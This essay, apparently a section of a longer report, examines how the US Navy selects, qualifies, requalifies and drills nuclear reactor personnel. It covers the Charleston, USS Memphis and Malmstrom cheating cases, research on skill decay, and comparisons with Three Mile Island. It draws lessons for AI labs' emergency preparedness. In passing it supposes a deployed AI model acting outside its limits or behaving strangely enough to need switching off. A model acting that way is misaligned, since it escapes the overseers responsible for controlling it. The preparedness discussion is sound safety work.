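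For the final project, the students design a naval reactor that, among other things, has to shut down safely even if one control rod is stuck outside the core. (The crew normally stops the reaction by inserting the control rods, which absorb the particles that keep it going.) The students then spend three weeks working shifts at a prototype and two weeks at a shipyard, to become familiar with the plants their decisions will affect.

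Back at headquarters, senior engineers give the new engineer technical assignments and review his work. They question him about the principles involved and about how his decisions would affect the fleet. Once they trust his judgement, they grant him signature authority, the right to approve proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors.

Signature authority comes in several levels, so an engineer might approve small changes long before he can approve large ones. If a shipyard proposes a different material for a valve seal, an engineer with the right level of authority can examine the evidence and sign. The ships then have to follow his decision, and his name stays on it.

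The first tour at headquarters lasts two to five years and is in effect a trial period. Naval Reactors does not ask engineers to stay if they can't do the job. If longer-serving engineers struggle and extra help doesn't work, the office moves them to a post where they can succeed or removes them.

Krahn wrote that a ship could telephone these engineers at headquarters at any time from Guam or Diego Garcia and usually get an answer during the call. Headquarters then confirmed any approval in writing within 24 hours.

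The office also posts its own representatives to the laboratories and shipyards. A future representative spends one or two years as an assistant at one site, studying it and taking regular written and oral examinations. The serving representative must endorse him before headquarters will give him a site of his own.

It is harder to examine someone for signature authority than for an operator's job, and the same is true of authority to approve an AI release. An operator's mistake may show up on a gauge within minutes, but a bad approval might not cause trouble for years. The senior engineers therefore have to judge a junior colleague mainly by his reasoning, and they may overrate reasoning that resembles their own.

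### How people lose a qualification

The Navy keeps a central list of people eligible for nuclear posts. Under the January 2025 instruction, an officer can lose her place on it after years away from such posts, even if she did nothing wrong. Her knowledge will have faded, and the equipment may have changed.

The Navy can also remove someone for poor performance or a lapse of integrity. The admiral in charge of Naval Reactors said in 2014 that anyone caught cheating, in training or at sea, would usually have to leave the programme and "generally" the Navy as well, according to Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014).

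On a ship, the captain can take a watchstander off duty immediately and make her requalify. The director's control over training and the advanced examinations makes the standard consistent, but it also leaves a candidate with few places to appeal if the director is wrong.

The list separates authority from trustworthiness and skill. An officer who has been away for years may still be trustworthy, and one who cheated may still be an excellent engineer, but the Navy won't let either of them run a reactor.

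Other rules in the instruction stop a ship from losing too much experience at once. The Navy staggers the replacement of key people so that, for example, a new captain and a new engineer don't arrive together. An outgoing officer also has a 30-day turnover with their successor. The successor can read the procedures in advance, but needs time to learn that a certain pump is unreliable or that one of the supervisors needs watching. This ties up two people in one job for a month.

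Rickover had a similar concern at headquarters, where he believed that nobody could master a nuclear assignment in a standard three- or four-year Navy tour. He repeatedly won extensions for his engineers, but the Navy promoted engineering officers who moved around, so staying with him ruined their chances of promotion. According to Krahn, some resigned from the Navy to stay on as civilians, and others left. By the 1960s headquarters had largely stopped hiring experienced people from outside and was training its own. An organisation that wants people to stay in a difficult job for years has to let them advance their careers without leaving it.

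### The stolen exams at Charleston

Qualification depends on honest exams. On 2 February 2014 a sailor at the Charleston training unit told his superiors that colleagues were cheating. The cheats were experienced enlisted sailors from the fleet working as instructors on one of the moored training ships. They had to pass a written exam to qualify there as engineering watch supervisor, a senior enlisted post.

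Somebody had copied the master file of exam questions and answers from a Navy computer years earlier. According to Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, sailors called the copies the "Pencil Files" and shared them by personal email, compact disk and thumb drive. The files held all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. A colleague would then give a candidate a "Pencil Number" to tell him which version to expect.

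The scheme had run since at least 2007. It was easy to keep going because the unit used the five versions of the exam in a predictable order. The unit had also barely changed the questions since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes. If the examiners had drawn 120 questions at random from a bank of several thousand, memorising the stolen answers would have been about as much work as learning the subject.

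*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that the Navy interviewed over 800 people in more than 950 interviews. Investigators implicated 78 enlisted sailors. Admiral John Richardson, then the director, met each of the accused and cleared 32 of them. He removed 34 from the programme, and the Navy began discharging them. Another two had played minor parts and received suspended punishments. The remaining 10, whom Richardson regarded as the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation in August 2014. He also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams. The investigators concluded that the commanders had not known about the cheating.

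The accused repeatedly told Richardson that they had thought they were unlikely to get caught and that they found the job of instructor stressful. He promised to reduce the pressure and strengthen ethics training, and the programme tightened control of access to the exams.

The failure to report the cheating is at least as worrying as the cheating itself. Investigators found that 32 people aboard the ship knew about the scheme, and seven of them said they had kept quiet because they feared repercussions. The sailor who came forward had hesitated because he thought so many people were involved. He reported it after reading about cheating among Air Force missile officers, which made him more afraid of being caught. The severe penalty for cheating may have discouraged reporting, since anyone who exposed the ring risked ending their friends' careers and possibly their own.

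Richardson insisted that the cheating had never put the reactors at risk. He may well be right, because the exam was only one check among several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unready candidate has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks: a written exam, an oral board and a series of observed watches. Only about 3% of unready candidates would pass all three. If everyone had the answers to the written exam, the figure would rise to 9%, but the other two checks would still stop most unready candidates.

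This calculation assumes the checks are independent, but at Charleston they may not have been. The people in the ring were instructors who supervised and examined others, so some could have been questioning candidates they had given answers to. They were also teaching students who had just joined the Navy's nuclear force, and students notice how their instructors behave.

### USS Memphis

Less than four years earlier, the Navy had found a cheating ring on the submarine USS Memphis. Sailors received answers by email before qualification exams, took tests unsupervised, and openly asked officers for the answer keys, according to *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*, an Associated Press report in the Christian Science Monitor. The submarine lost about 10% of its crew to disciplinary measures.

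The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010) reported that the captain, Commander Charles Maher, lost his post in November 2010 while the Navy was still investigating 10 of his crew, although nobody accused him of taking part. His removal fits Rickover's rule that one identifiable person must answer for a job. The Navy applied the rule less strictly at Charleston, where the executive officer who approved the exams avoided punishment partly because he had been in the post for only a short time.

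A crew member of the Memphis complained that cheating was common throughout the submarine force and that the punishments were unfair. He compared them to losing a driving licence for life for going 60 in a 55 zone. The inspector general of the Atlantic submarine force investigated, and the force's commander dismissed the complaint as unsubstantiated.

Some former officers were not convinced. Christopher Brownfield, who had served on the submarine USS Hartford, described cheating there in a book and said investigators never contacted him. He also said that much of the help came as hints, which people might not have considered cheating. Admiral Kirkland Donald, then the director of Naval Reactors, told the head of the Navy in a 2010 email that there had been several notable cases and that the problem was not solved. These accounts show that the Memphis was not the only case, though they don't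 prove that cheating was widespread.

The former officers also blamed the exams. In an earlier Associated Press report, which Old Salt Blog's *Cheating Scandal on Submarine USS Memphis* reproduced, they said that sailors knew how to handle the reactor. They said that captains competing to show how proficient their crews were had made the tests harder and harder, until the questions had little to do with the work. Brownfield said he knew nobody on his ship who could have passed the nuclear exam honestly at the first attempt.

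The complaint is plausible, although critics who have left an organisation may exaggerate, and people who cheated have a reason to call the exam pointless. The Navy could test it by giving experienced operators with good records a new exam with questions they had not seen. If they regularly failed, the exam would probably be measuring the wrong things.

### The missile officers at Malmstrom

The case that alarmed the sailor at Charleston happened at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where officers staff the underground control centres for nuclear missiles. Like naval nuclear operators, they had to prove their competence regularly, in their case through monthly written exams. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that many of them had been sharing answers by phone. Investigators looking into drug use had found test material on officers' phones.

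The investigation grew to cover 100 officers. Commanders said at the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that they had substantiated 79 of the 88 cases reviewed by then. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 officers had sent or received answers, three had asked for them without success, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Four officers were at the centre of the ring.

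The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed 100%. Some commanders decided promotions on these scores alone, and officers feared that a single error could damage their careers. Lowther (2015), who had been a member of the investigating team, wrote in *A year later* that none of them had cheated in order to pass.

Once enough people had the answers, a perfect score no longer showed who knew the most. The emphasis on perfection also discouraged officers from revealing their weaknesses, so instructors had less chance to correct them. The commanders admitted they had let training, where people should be free to make mistakes, merge with evaluation.

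Lowther also described longer-term causes. After the Cold War the Air Force cut the missile force's funding and staff, and many officers concluded that nobody valued their work. When mistakes came to light in 2007 and 2008, their superiors responded mainly with tougher inspections, which put more pressure on overworked crews. Many current and former officers told Lowther that this had helped motivate the cheating.

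The Air Force punished the officers more lightly than the Navy did its instructors. Sixteen had lost pay and received reprimands by February 2015, and most of the others had received milder administrative measures. Ten of their superiors fared worse, although none had taken part. The base's missile wing commander resigned and the Air Force removed nine other leaders. The Air Force may have been lenient with the officers partly because Malmstrom was short of people and already borrowing crews from two other bases.

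The Air Force soon switched the monthly exams from percentage scores to pass or fail, then replaced them with an extra monthly session in a launch-control simulator, where crews can make mistakes without losing their right to go on duty. It also moved instructors into the squadrons whose crews they trained, and planned for officers to spend three years on crews, then three as instructors or evaluators. It gave the missile force $160 million, and the command that runs the force got funding for 1,102 more posts.

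Lowther returned a year after the investigation, interviewed more than 50 people and found a marked improvement. That is encouraging, but he had helped to write the recommendations, and some experienced officers feared that a new commander would move the money elsewhere. He gave no measure of whether cheating had stopped, and the end of the monthly tests had also left fewer opportunities to cheat.

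The Navy's remedy at Charleston was mostly to protect the exam, whereas the Air Force got rid of a test that had stopped being useful. The better approach depends on what the test is for. A monthly test for people who are already qualified mainly shows what they need to practise, so it makes sense to lower the stakes. An exam that decides whether someone may supervise a reactor has to have consequences, so its questions have to be kept secret and changed often.

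All three investigations were about written tests, perhaps partly because cheating on a written test leaves evidence, such as an answer key that stays on a phone or thumb drive for years. If a friendly supervisor signs a qualification card without asking any questions, the signature looks the same as an honest one, and investigators would have to examine the candidate again to detect the difference.

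## What do repeated drills add after people have qualified?

Repeated drills give qualified watchstanders practice at emergencies. Routine shifts keep them familiar with normal operation, but a watchstander can go months without seeing a serious fault and then have a minute or two to deal with one correctly. Nuclear crews therefore run casualty drills, in which someone creates or simulates a fault and the people on shift respond as though it were real.

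### How a casualty drill runs

*Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, describes the Navy's drills. The engineering manual for nuclear ships lists the drills each crew must hold and specifies whether the crew should carry out the actions, only walk through them, or do some of each. Each ship keeps approved drill guides. Monitors and safety observers run the drills, sometimes without warning the crew.

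Training manuals for engineers on the Navy's other ships give more detail, and nuclear crews probably work similarly. The engineer officer writes the drill plan and the captain approves it. According to *Correction and Prevention of Casualties*, the plan has to allow for any safety devices that are out of order, how well trained the people on shift are, and which circuits must stay powered. *Engineering Casualty Control Evaluation Team (ECCET)* calls for enough observers to watch every station and a file of scenarios for each type of casualty that could reasonably happen to the plant.

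Suppose a submarine crew is drilling for an oil leak on one of the ship's two turbine generators. A monitor pours water on the deck and tells the sailor on watch that it is oil. She reports the leak to the control room and starts her immediate actions, the few steps she has to know by heart because there is no time to look them up. The engineering officer of the watch orders an operator to move the ship's electrical load to the other generator and warns the officer driving the submarine that less power is available.

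Once the situation is stable, the team opens the written procedure and works through the follow-up actions, such as checking that the first steps worked and isolating the leaking pipe. The control room operator might actually move the electrical load, while the sailor only points to the valve she would close. The monitor beside her writes down whether she chose the right valve and how long she took to find it.

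Other rules limit the danger. Under *Engineering Operational Sequencing System*, the person who starts the fault first needs permission from the officer in charge of the ship's bridge, and the observers step in if a real hazard develops. The *Surface Force Training Manual* allows time-outs, which freeze the drill. *General Drill Precautions* requires the observers to hold a debrief afterwards, write down what went wrong and pass the lessons to the whole crew. They can then run the drill again with the next shift, or with the same one if it did badly.

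### Drills, lectures and ordinary shifts

Drills are one part of what the Navy calls recurring training. Denton listed lectures, seminars, examinations and practical work such as starting up and shutting down equipment. Someone senior to the lecturer usually monitors the lectures, and the practical work lets sailors apply the theory. The Navy meant the examinations to challenge even the most knowledgeable people aboard, which fits former officers' complaint that the tests had become too hard.

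In 1979, every watchstander had to requalify completely every two years. An engineering officer of the watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month in that position. If he missed them, the ship took him off the list until he finished whatever extra training its engineer set.

The number of drills varied a lot with the ship's schedule. In the Naval Submarine League's *Why These Concepts are Incompatible*, a junior officer described how one submarine prepared for its yearly reactor inspection. The crew held two sets of drills a day, five days a week, for most of the patrol, and three a day in the last few weeks. Each person also had 6 to 12 hours of training a week. This crew was working unusually hard for the inspection, so others may have done much less.

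The British system was similar. *The Safe Operation of Nuclear Submarines* (1979), by Royal Navy officers Jacobsen, Meadows and Palmer, describes a typical day at sea. Crews did maintenance and drills in the morning and drilled again in the evening for fires, flooding and injuries. When operations allowed, the evening drills also included deliberately shutting down the reactor.

British crews used a computer-controlled simulator at their base to practise emergencies they could not safely create at sea. Each operator had to spend at least 18 hours a year on it, with no more than six months between sessions, and the average was 22.8 hours. The shift trained together, and captains came too, so that they would understand how the reactor and the steering of the submarine affected each other. A submarine that had been out of operation for more than three months had to pass checks in stages before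 it could go to sea, dive in shallow water and then enter the deep ocean.

Figures from Jacobsen and colleagues also help explain why real emergencies are not enough practice. An operating submarine could expect an unplanned or precautionary reactor shutdown about once every 22 weeks, so with three shifts taking turns, each would handle one roughly every 15 months. Operator mistakes caused 29 of the 106 shutdowns over five years.

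### How quickly skills fade

People forget a skill partly because they stop having to recall it. Continuing to practice after first succeeding helps because the response becomes more automatic and takes less concentration. People also remember a skill better in surroundings like those where they learned it, because familiar sights and sounds act as reminders. This is a reason to drill a crew on its own equipment.

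*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from earlier studies. In a typical study, researchers trained a group, tested it, and tested it again after some time without practice. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

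| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss | Share of newly trained people who would beat the average person now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | None | About 50% |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 | 84% |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 | 94% |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 | 82% |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 | 92% |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 | 85% |
| Over 1 year | 3 | 1.27 | 90% |

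The losses are large but don't rise steadily. Nobody's skills improve between the second week and the third month, so the dip in losses must come from differences between the studies, which tested different people on different tasks. Only three results cover more than a year. For that period, Arthur and colleagues reported a loss of 1.4 standard deviations and mistakenly wrote that the average person was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. A loss of that size means that the average person would now do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training, which is a much bigger drop.

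The loss was also larger for mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than for physical ones (0.75). It was larger when researchers measured accuracy (1.00) than when they measured speed (0.32). Someone might therefore work through an emergency almost as fast as before while making many more mistakes.

Evidence is mixed on whether people retain fixed sequences, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that they do, but suspected that the comparison was unfair because most of the mental tasks in their data were open-ended. A later review of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, linked fixed sequences to greater loss. An emergency procedure usually involves both kinds of task, because the crew has to work out what is wrong before it can follow the right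 sequence.

Most of the 1998 data came from laboratories, where people often learned artificial tasks they had no reason to remember. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger review, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills that involve physical movement. In that review, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or roughly half a standard deviation after six months. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

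That is slower than the 1998 figures suggest, and it is probably the better guide to how quickly people lose skill at opening valves and working switches. It may understate how quickly they lose skill at diagnosing a fault from conflicting gauges, or deciding whether strange behaviour in an AI model justifies switching it off. Even at this slower rate, a shift that met a real shutdown only every 15 months would have lost most of its gain in accuracy between shutdowns.

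### What simulator studies have found

One of the best tests of how often people should practise emergency skills is a 2019 trial by Robert Anderson and colleagues, which randomly assigned 167 health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a dummy every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year. The monthly group had only 26 people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but yearly practice clearly left most people short of the standard.

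It is harder to show that practice changes what happens to real patients. In a 2002 trial, Neal Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to normal training, either alone or with extra practice on a virtual-reality simulator. The simulator group later made about a sixth as many errors when removing patients' gallbladders. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of simulation in medical training, most of which compared it with no extra training. The average benefit was about 1.2 standard deviations for knowledge but only 0.5 for effects on patients. Half a standard deviation is still useful, but anyone who judges a drill programme by test scores will overestimate its effect on the job.

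The closest medical equivalent to a casualty drill may be practice for shoulder dystocia, a rare emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Timothy Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that after a hospital in Bristol began training all its maternity staff for it, the share of these births that injured the baby fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. They compared the years before and after the training, so other improvements at the hospital may explain some of the fall.

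In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots on flying by hand, which automation had largely taken over. Their physical control of the aircraft had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without the moving map or noticing that an instrument had failed. This fits Arthur's results and is worrying for AI labs, where nearly all the work in an emergency would be mental.

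### The rules for civilian reactor operators

US civilian reactor operators must requalify under NRC rules (10 CFR Part 55). Each cycle can last at most 24 months and includes a comprehensive written exam. Operators also take an operating test every year in which they respond to simulated faults, normally on a simulator that reproduces their own control room.

To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under the direction of an active operator before returning to the job. In 1979, the Navy's minimum of two short watches a month came to 24 hours a quarter, although an officer at sea would normally have stood far more.

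Civilian rules were looser than the Navy's when Denton compared the two systems shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Civilian operators had to pass yearly written exams and handle the reactor's controls at least ten times in two years, but they could practise an emergency procedure by standing at the control panel and describing what they would do. Many companies used simulators, but the rules didn't require them. Denton called the two systems' casualty drill requirements similar, which seems generous to the civilian side, since the Navy expected crews to operate the equipment as far as practical. The Navy's examining board also watched drills every year, while NRC inspectors didn't watch them.

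An operator who works every week for two years will know the control room well but may never have seen a major leak, so she needs drills as well as a minimum number of shifts. Drills can't replace the shifts, because an operator who does well on the simulator but seldom works a shift will know the emergency procedure but miss the small signs that something is wrong in her own plant.

### Disaster exercises at internet companies

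Large internet companies have rehearsed failures for years, although no regulator requires it. Google has run a company-wide programme called Disaster Recovery Testing since 2006, in which teams disable systems or simulate the loss of a data centre. Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers find weaknesses while they are at their desks.

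Google's engineers also use a role-playing exercise called Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer plays the person on call, who has to respond when an alarm sounds. A colleague describes the symptoms, often from a past incident, and answers questions such as "What does the error log show?" Nobody touches a live system. New engineers practise diagnosis under mild pressure, and the rest of the team learns by watching.

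Exercises like Chaos Monkey mostly test software, while a casualty drill mostly tests people. When Chaos Monkey switches off a server, the best result is that the service keeps working without any engineer having to act. The role-play is much closer to what the Navy does, but it doesn't test whether the engineer can find the right button or still has permission to press it.

AI labs could use the same methods to prepare for weight theft, a model acting outside its limits or the emergency withdrawal of a model, and two have promised exercises of this kind. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year so that staff would have practised responses ready for fast-moving emergencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised exercises for scenarios such as a pause in training, a security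 incident involving model weights, and severe failures in a deployed model, including cases in which the company would have to restrict access.

Both companies have since rewritten these policies, and in any case a promise is weak evidence of what a company does. An outsider would need to know who took part in a drill, whether they used the real controls, how long they took and what the company fixed afterwards. The US government's cybersecurity agency has also run a four-hour discussion exercise about an attack on an AI system, in June 2024, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the participants. People can learn whom to call from a discussion like this, but it doesn't test whether an engineer on the night shift could withdraw a model in ten minutes.

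### Three objections to drills

The most serious complaint is that crews learn to perform the drill without learning the skill it is meant to teach. On the submarine officer's second boat, the captain gave watchstanders scripts for what to say, to whom and when. He also spent hours matching each shift to the drills it could perform best, and the boat received an "excellent" on its reactor inspection. The officer compared his shipmates to trained puppets. Carlson, a lieutenant who wrote another prize essay for the League, described instructors who taught sailors the best way to do a task, then a different way to do it when inspectors were watching.

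Both men were arguing for reform, and neither measured how common the problem was. But experimental evidence supports them. In 2013 Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came the way it always did in training, but their responses were worse and varied much more from one pilot to another when the same emergency came unexpectedly.

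Varied and unannounced drills could better prepare staff for surprises. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten airline pilots, one with predictable scenarios and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group coped better with a later surprise. The Navy already had surprise inspections, and according to the submarine officer, ships normally did very well on them, with slightly lower grades than on scheduled ones. He wanted the Navy to give no more than 72 hours' notice and to grade ships only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In a handbook for its nuclear sites, the Department of Energy tells them to include injuries and other likely events in drills, as well as equipment failures.

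Drills should still script the immediate actions, which work because everyone does them the same way without stopping to think. The symptoms, time of day and complications should vary, so that people have to recognise which actions are needed.

Drills also take up working time. In 1978–79 the Royal Navy spent 36 of its fleet submarines' 386 available weeks, or about 9%, on training and safety preparations. The American officer complained more about balance. While his crew prepared for the reactor inspection, only about 1 drill in 14 dealt with anything else, on a ship that was supposed to be ready for war. Carlson pointed to the frigate USS Stark, which two Iraqi missiles hit in May 1987. He said the crew had just finished a full day of engineering drills for an inspection, although the ship was heading into a dangerous area. He did not claim that the drills were the main cause, and his account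 is too brief to show that they contributed at all.

Most of this burden came from preparing for a graded inspection, and a lab could avoid much of it by keeping practice separate from grading. An hour of drills a month would take less than 1% of a normal working year. The resuscitation trial suggests that short, frequent sessions are also a better use of time than one long day a year. The burden would be greater for a small team, because the experts who do the work usually also have to design and observe the drills.

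Finally, a drill can cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for. A drill that shuts down the reactor leaves a submarine without its main source of power for some minutes, so British crews held these drills only when operations allowed. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of safety equipment, not a drill, but the operators had disabled some of the reactor's protections to run the test.

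*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a much milder scare at the company. Engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it without their realizing. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google could not use important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but that failed, and they needed about an hour to restore access another way.

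The Navy addresses most of this risk by requiring the captain to approve the plan, letting observers freeze the drill, and having the crew walk through any step too dangerous to carry out. Internet companies and AI labs can also often build a full copy of a system and break that instead. They eventually have to test the live controls, since a copy may have different permissions or much less traffic. They should first rehearse how to undo the test, which Google's engineers admitted they had not done.

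## Did careful selection and training produce the Navy's safety record, and did it work elsewhere?

Careful selection and training probably contributed to the Navy's safety record, but nobody can say how much, because the Navy did several other things well at the same time. Crawford, who helped to run Rickover's interviews, wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* that the extraordinary care given to choosing and training people is what distinguishes the naval programme from others. One way to test the effect of selection and training is to look at organisations that borrowed the Navy's methods without the rest of its system, as American power companies and the Department of Energy tried to do. A government advisory board on biology decided against something similar.

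### What "no reactor accident" covers

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. This does not rule out releases the Navy considers harmless. In 2008, for example, it disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking very slightly radioactive water for up to two years, including in foreign ports.

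The programme described its record more precisely in the 1970s, after about 1,400 reactor-years of operation. According to a hearing abstract held by OSTI, the Energy Department's archive of technical reports, no accident had damaged the fuel or released fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms. Neither description covers pump failures, unplanned shutdowns or operators' mistakes, so the record doesn't show how many close calls there have been.

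It also leaves out ships that sank for other reasons. USS Thresher went down in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact sequence, but the usual explanation is that a pipe or an electrical system failed, the reactor shut itself down, and the crew could not restart it or empty the ballast tanks in time. On that account, the reactor shut down as designed, but this left the ship without the power it needed to surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures to let crews restart reactors more quickly. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, and the cause is still disputed.

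Outsiders can check part of the record. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbours, and the programme cites university studies of more than 85,000 submariners and 370,000 shipyard workers that found no cancer risk linked to radiation. However, the Navy doesn't publish its log of reactor mishaps, and civilian regulators review the safety of its ships but don't license the reactors.

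Even a perfect record over 7,600 reactor-years is consistent with a true accident rate as high as about 1 in 2,500 reactor-years, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming accidents are rare and independent. With 97 reactors running, that rate would mean about one accident every 26 years.

American power companies have operated reactors for close to 5,000 reactor-years and had one accident that melted much of a reactor core. If the Navy's true rate were also one per 5,000 reactor-years, it would still have had about a 22% chance of having no such accident to date. The comparison is rough, because one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate and power-station reactors are much bigger than the Navy's. Still, the two records are closer than they look when one accident is compared with none.

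### Rival explanations

Rickover gave design much of the credit for the Navy's safety record. He told Congress in May 1979 that he designed for the worst believable circumstances, while others relied on averages, and that he built a copy of each new plant on land to test before the ship's own reactor ran. The plants could handle ordinary disturbances without anyone acting at once. He also refused to thin the shielding. Removing 100 tons of it would have made a typical submarine only 2% lighter and exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation.

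The small size of naval reactors also helps keep them safe. Exact figures are secret, but outside estimates suggest a submarine reactor has less than a tenth of the power of a large civilian one. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and most meltdowns happen because operators or equipment fail to remove it. A smaller reactor produces much less of this heat.

Yet the design also depended on the crew. Rickover kept the systems simple and used as little automatic control as possible, so that operators ran the plant directly. The plant was forgiving enough for this to be safe, and Rickover could leave out complicated automatic equipment because the operators were well trained. It is therefore hard to separate the contribution of design from that of training.

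Central control may have mattered as much as selection and training. Ships reported equipment problems and mistakes directly to headquarters, and captains wrote to Rickover regularly about their plants and their training. When one ship learned something, headquarters changed the manuals for all of them. The people in charge also stayed, and in 1979 about a quarter of the headquarters engineers had been there for more than 20 years. According to Krahn, Westinghouse had run the Bettis laboratory since the start, and Naval Reactors negotiated most of its contracts with one long-standing supplier. Congress supported the programme steadily throughout.

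To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare accidents on ships with the same reactor but differently trained crews. That comparison isn't possible in the Navy, because it gave every crew much the same training and there have been no reactor accidents.

The Navy could better judge whether selection and training improve safety by studying smaller failures. Inspectors examine every ship, and headquarters receives reports of every malfunction, so the Navy could check whether crews with better examination results make fewer mistakes. If it has done this, it hasn't published the results. The best public clue may be radiation exposure. The total received by sailors and shipyard workers in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. Exposure depends partly on how carefully people plan and carry out each job, though better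 equipment may explain some of the fall.

The Soviet navy also ran pressurised-water reactors in submarines and had several fatal accidents. Eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks of a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten died in an explosion during refuelling at a shipyard in 1985. These accidents show that naval reactors are not safe just because they are small. But the Soviet and American programmes differed in design, workmanship and pace of construction as well as training, so the comparison gives only a hint of how much training mattered.

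The US Army's experience suggests that reactor design mattered more than training. In January 1961 three servicemen died at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. On that reactor, moving a single rod could start a runaway reaction. Naval Reactors required that a plant could be shut down even with one rod stuck out, which would have made the mistake far less dangerous. Better training might also have prevented the mistake.

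Rickover himself supervised a civilian plant, the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania. It began operating in 1957 with staff from an ordinary electricity company and ran for 25 years without a serious accident. His methods therefore did not depend on military discipline. However, Shippingport also had his engineers, his design and his inspectors, so its record doesn't show which of them mattered.

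Rickover thought it was a mistake to single out selection and training. He told Congress that every part of the programme depended on the others, and that people could not keep the pieces they liked and discard those that were "too hard". An admiral whose ships kept breaking down once requested a copy of the programme's procedure for finding faulty equipment, and it didn't help him. Rickover may have been right, but his claim is difficult to disprove, because whenever somebody copied part of the system and failed, he could blame the missing parts.

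### Power stations after Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

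The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, so they thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was actually losing water, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped from the building.

All four members of the control-room crew on the morning of the Three Mile Island accident had trained in the nuclear Navy, which suggests that the benefits of naval training don't automatically carry over to another job. Both the Navy and the power company had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because a full system cannot absorb sudden changes in pressure. That is good advice in most situations, but it led them to do the wrong thing when a valve stuck open at the top of the pressuriser.

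The rules for civilian operators were much weaker than the Navy's. As Denton reported that July, the NRC gave companies guidance on whom to choose but took no direct part in selection, and more than half of the people chosen to staff a new plant had little or no nuclear experience. Replacement operators at a running plant took a course of about six months, with only one week on a simulator. Navy students got about 700 hours in the classroom, then six months at a working reactor. The NRC licensed only the people at the controls and their supervisors, so it did not examine the rest of the plant's staff.

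The NRC's commissioners had asked for this comparison within five weeks of the accident. Rickover testified to Congress before Denton finished it. He declined to judge the accident, saying that the facts weren't all in and that there might be lawsuits. According to Yang, he spent most of his testimony on selection and training. He explained why he didn't admit everyone with good enough grades and let the course weed people out. He said it was wasteful to train people he could see would fail, and that some who could pass should never be in charge of a reactor. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, wrote to thank him and called the section on operator training especially helpful.

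President Carter had appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It reported at the end of October, and the U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) records a joint hearing held on 31 October. The commission found that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. But it mostly blamed the people who had prepared the operators. The operators' training met the NRC's standards and was adequate for normal running, but paid too little attention to serious accidents. A candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing exam and still pass. The simulator the operators had used could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure, the combination they faced that morning.

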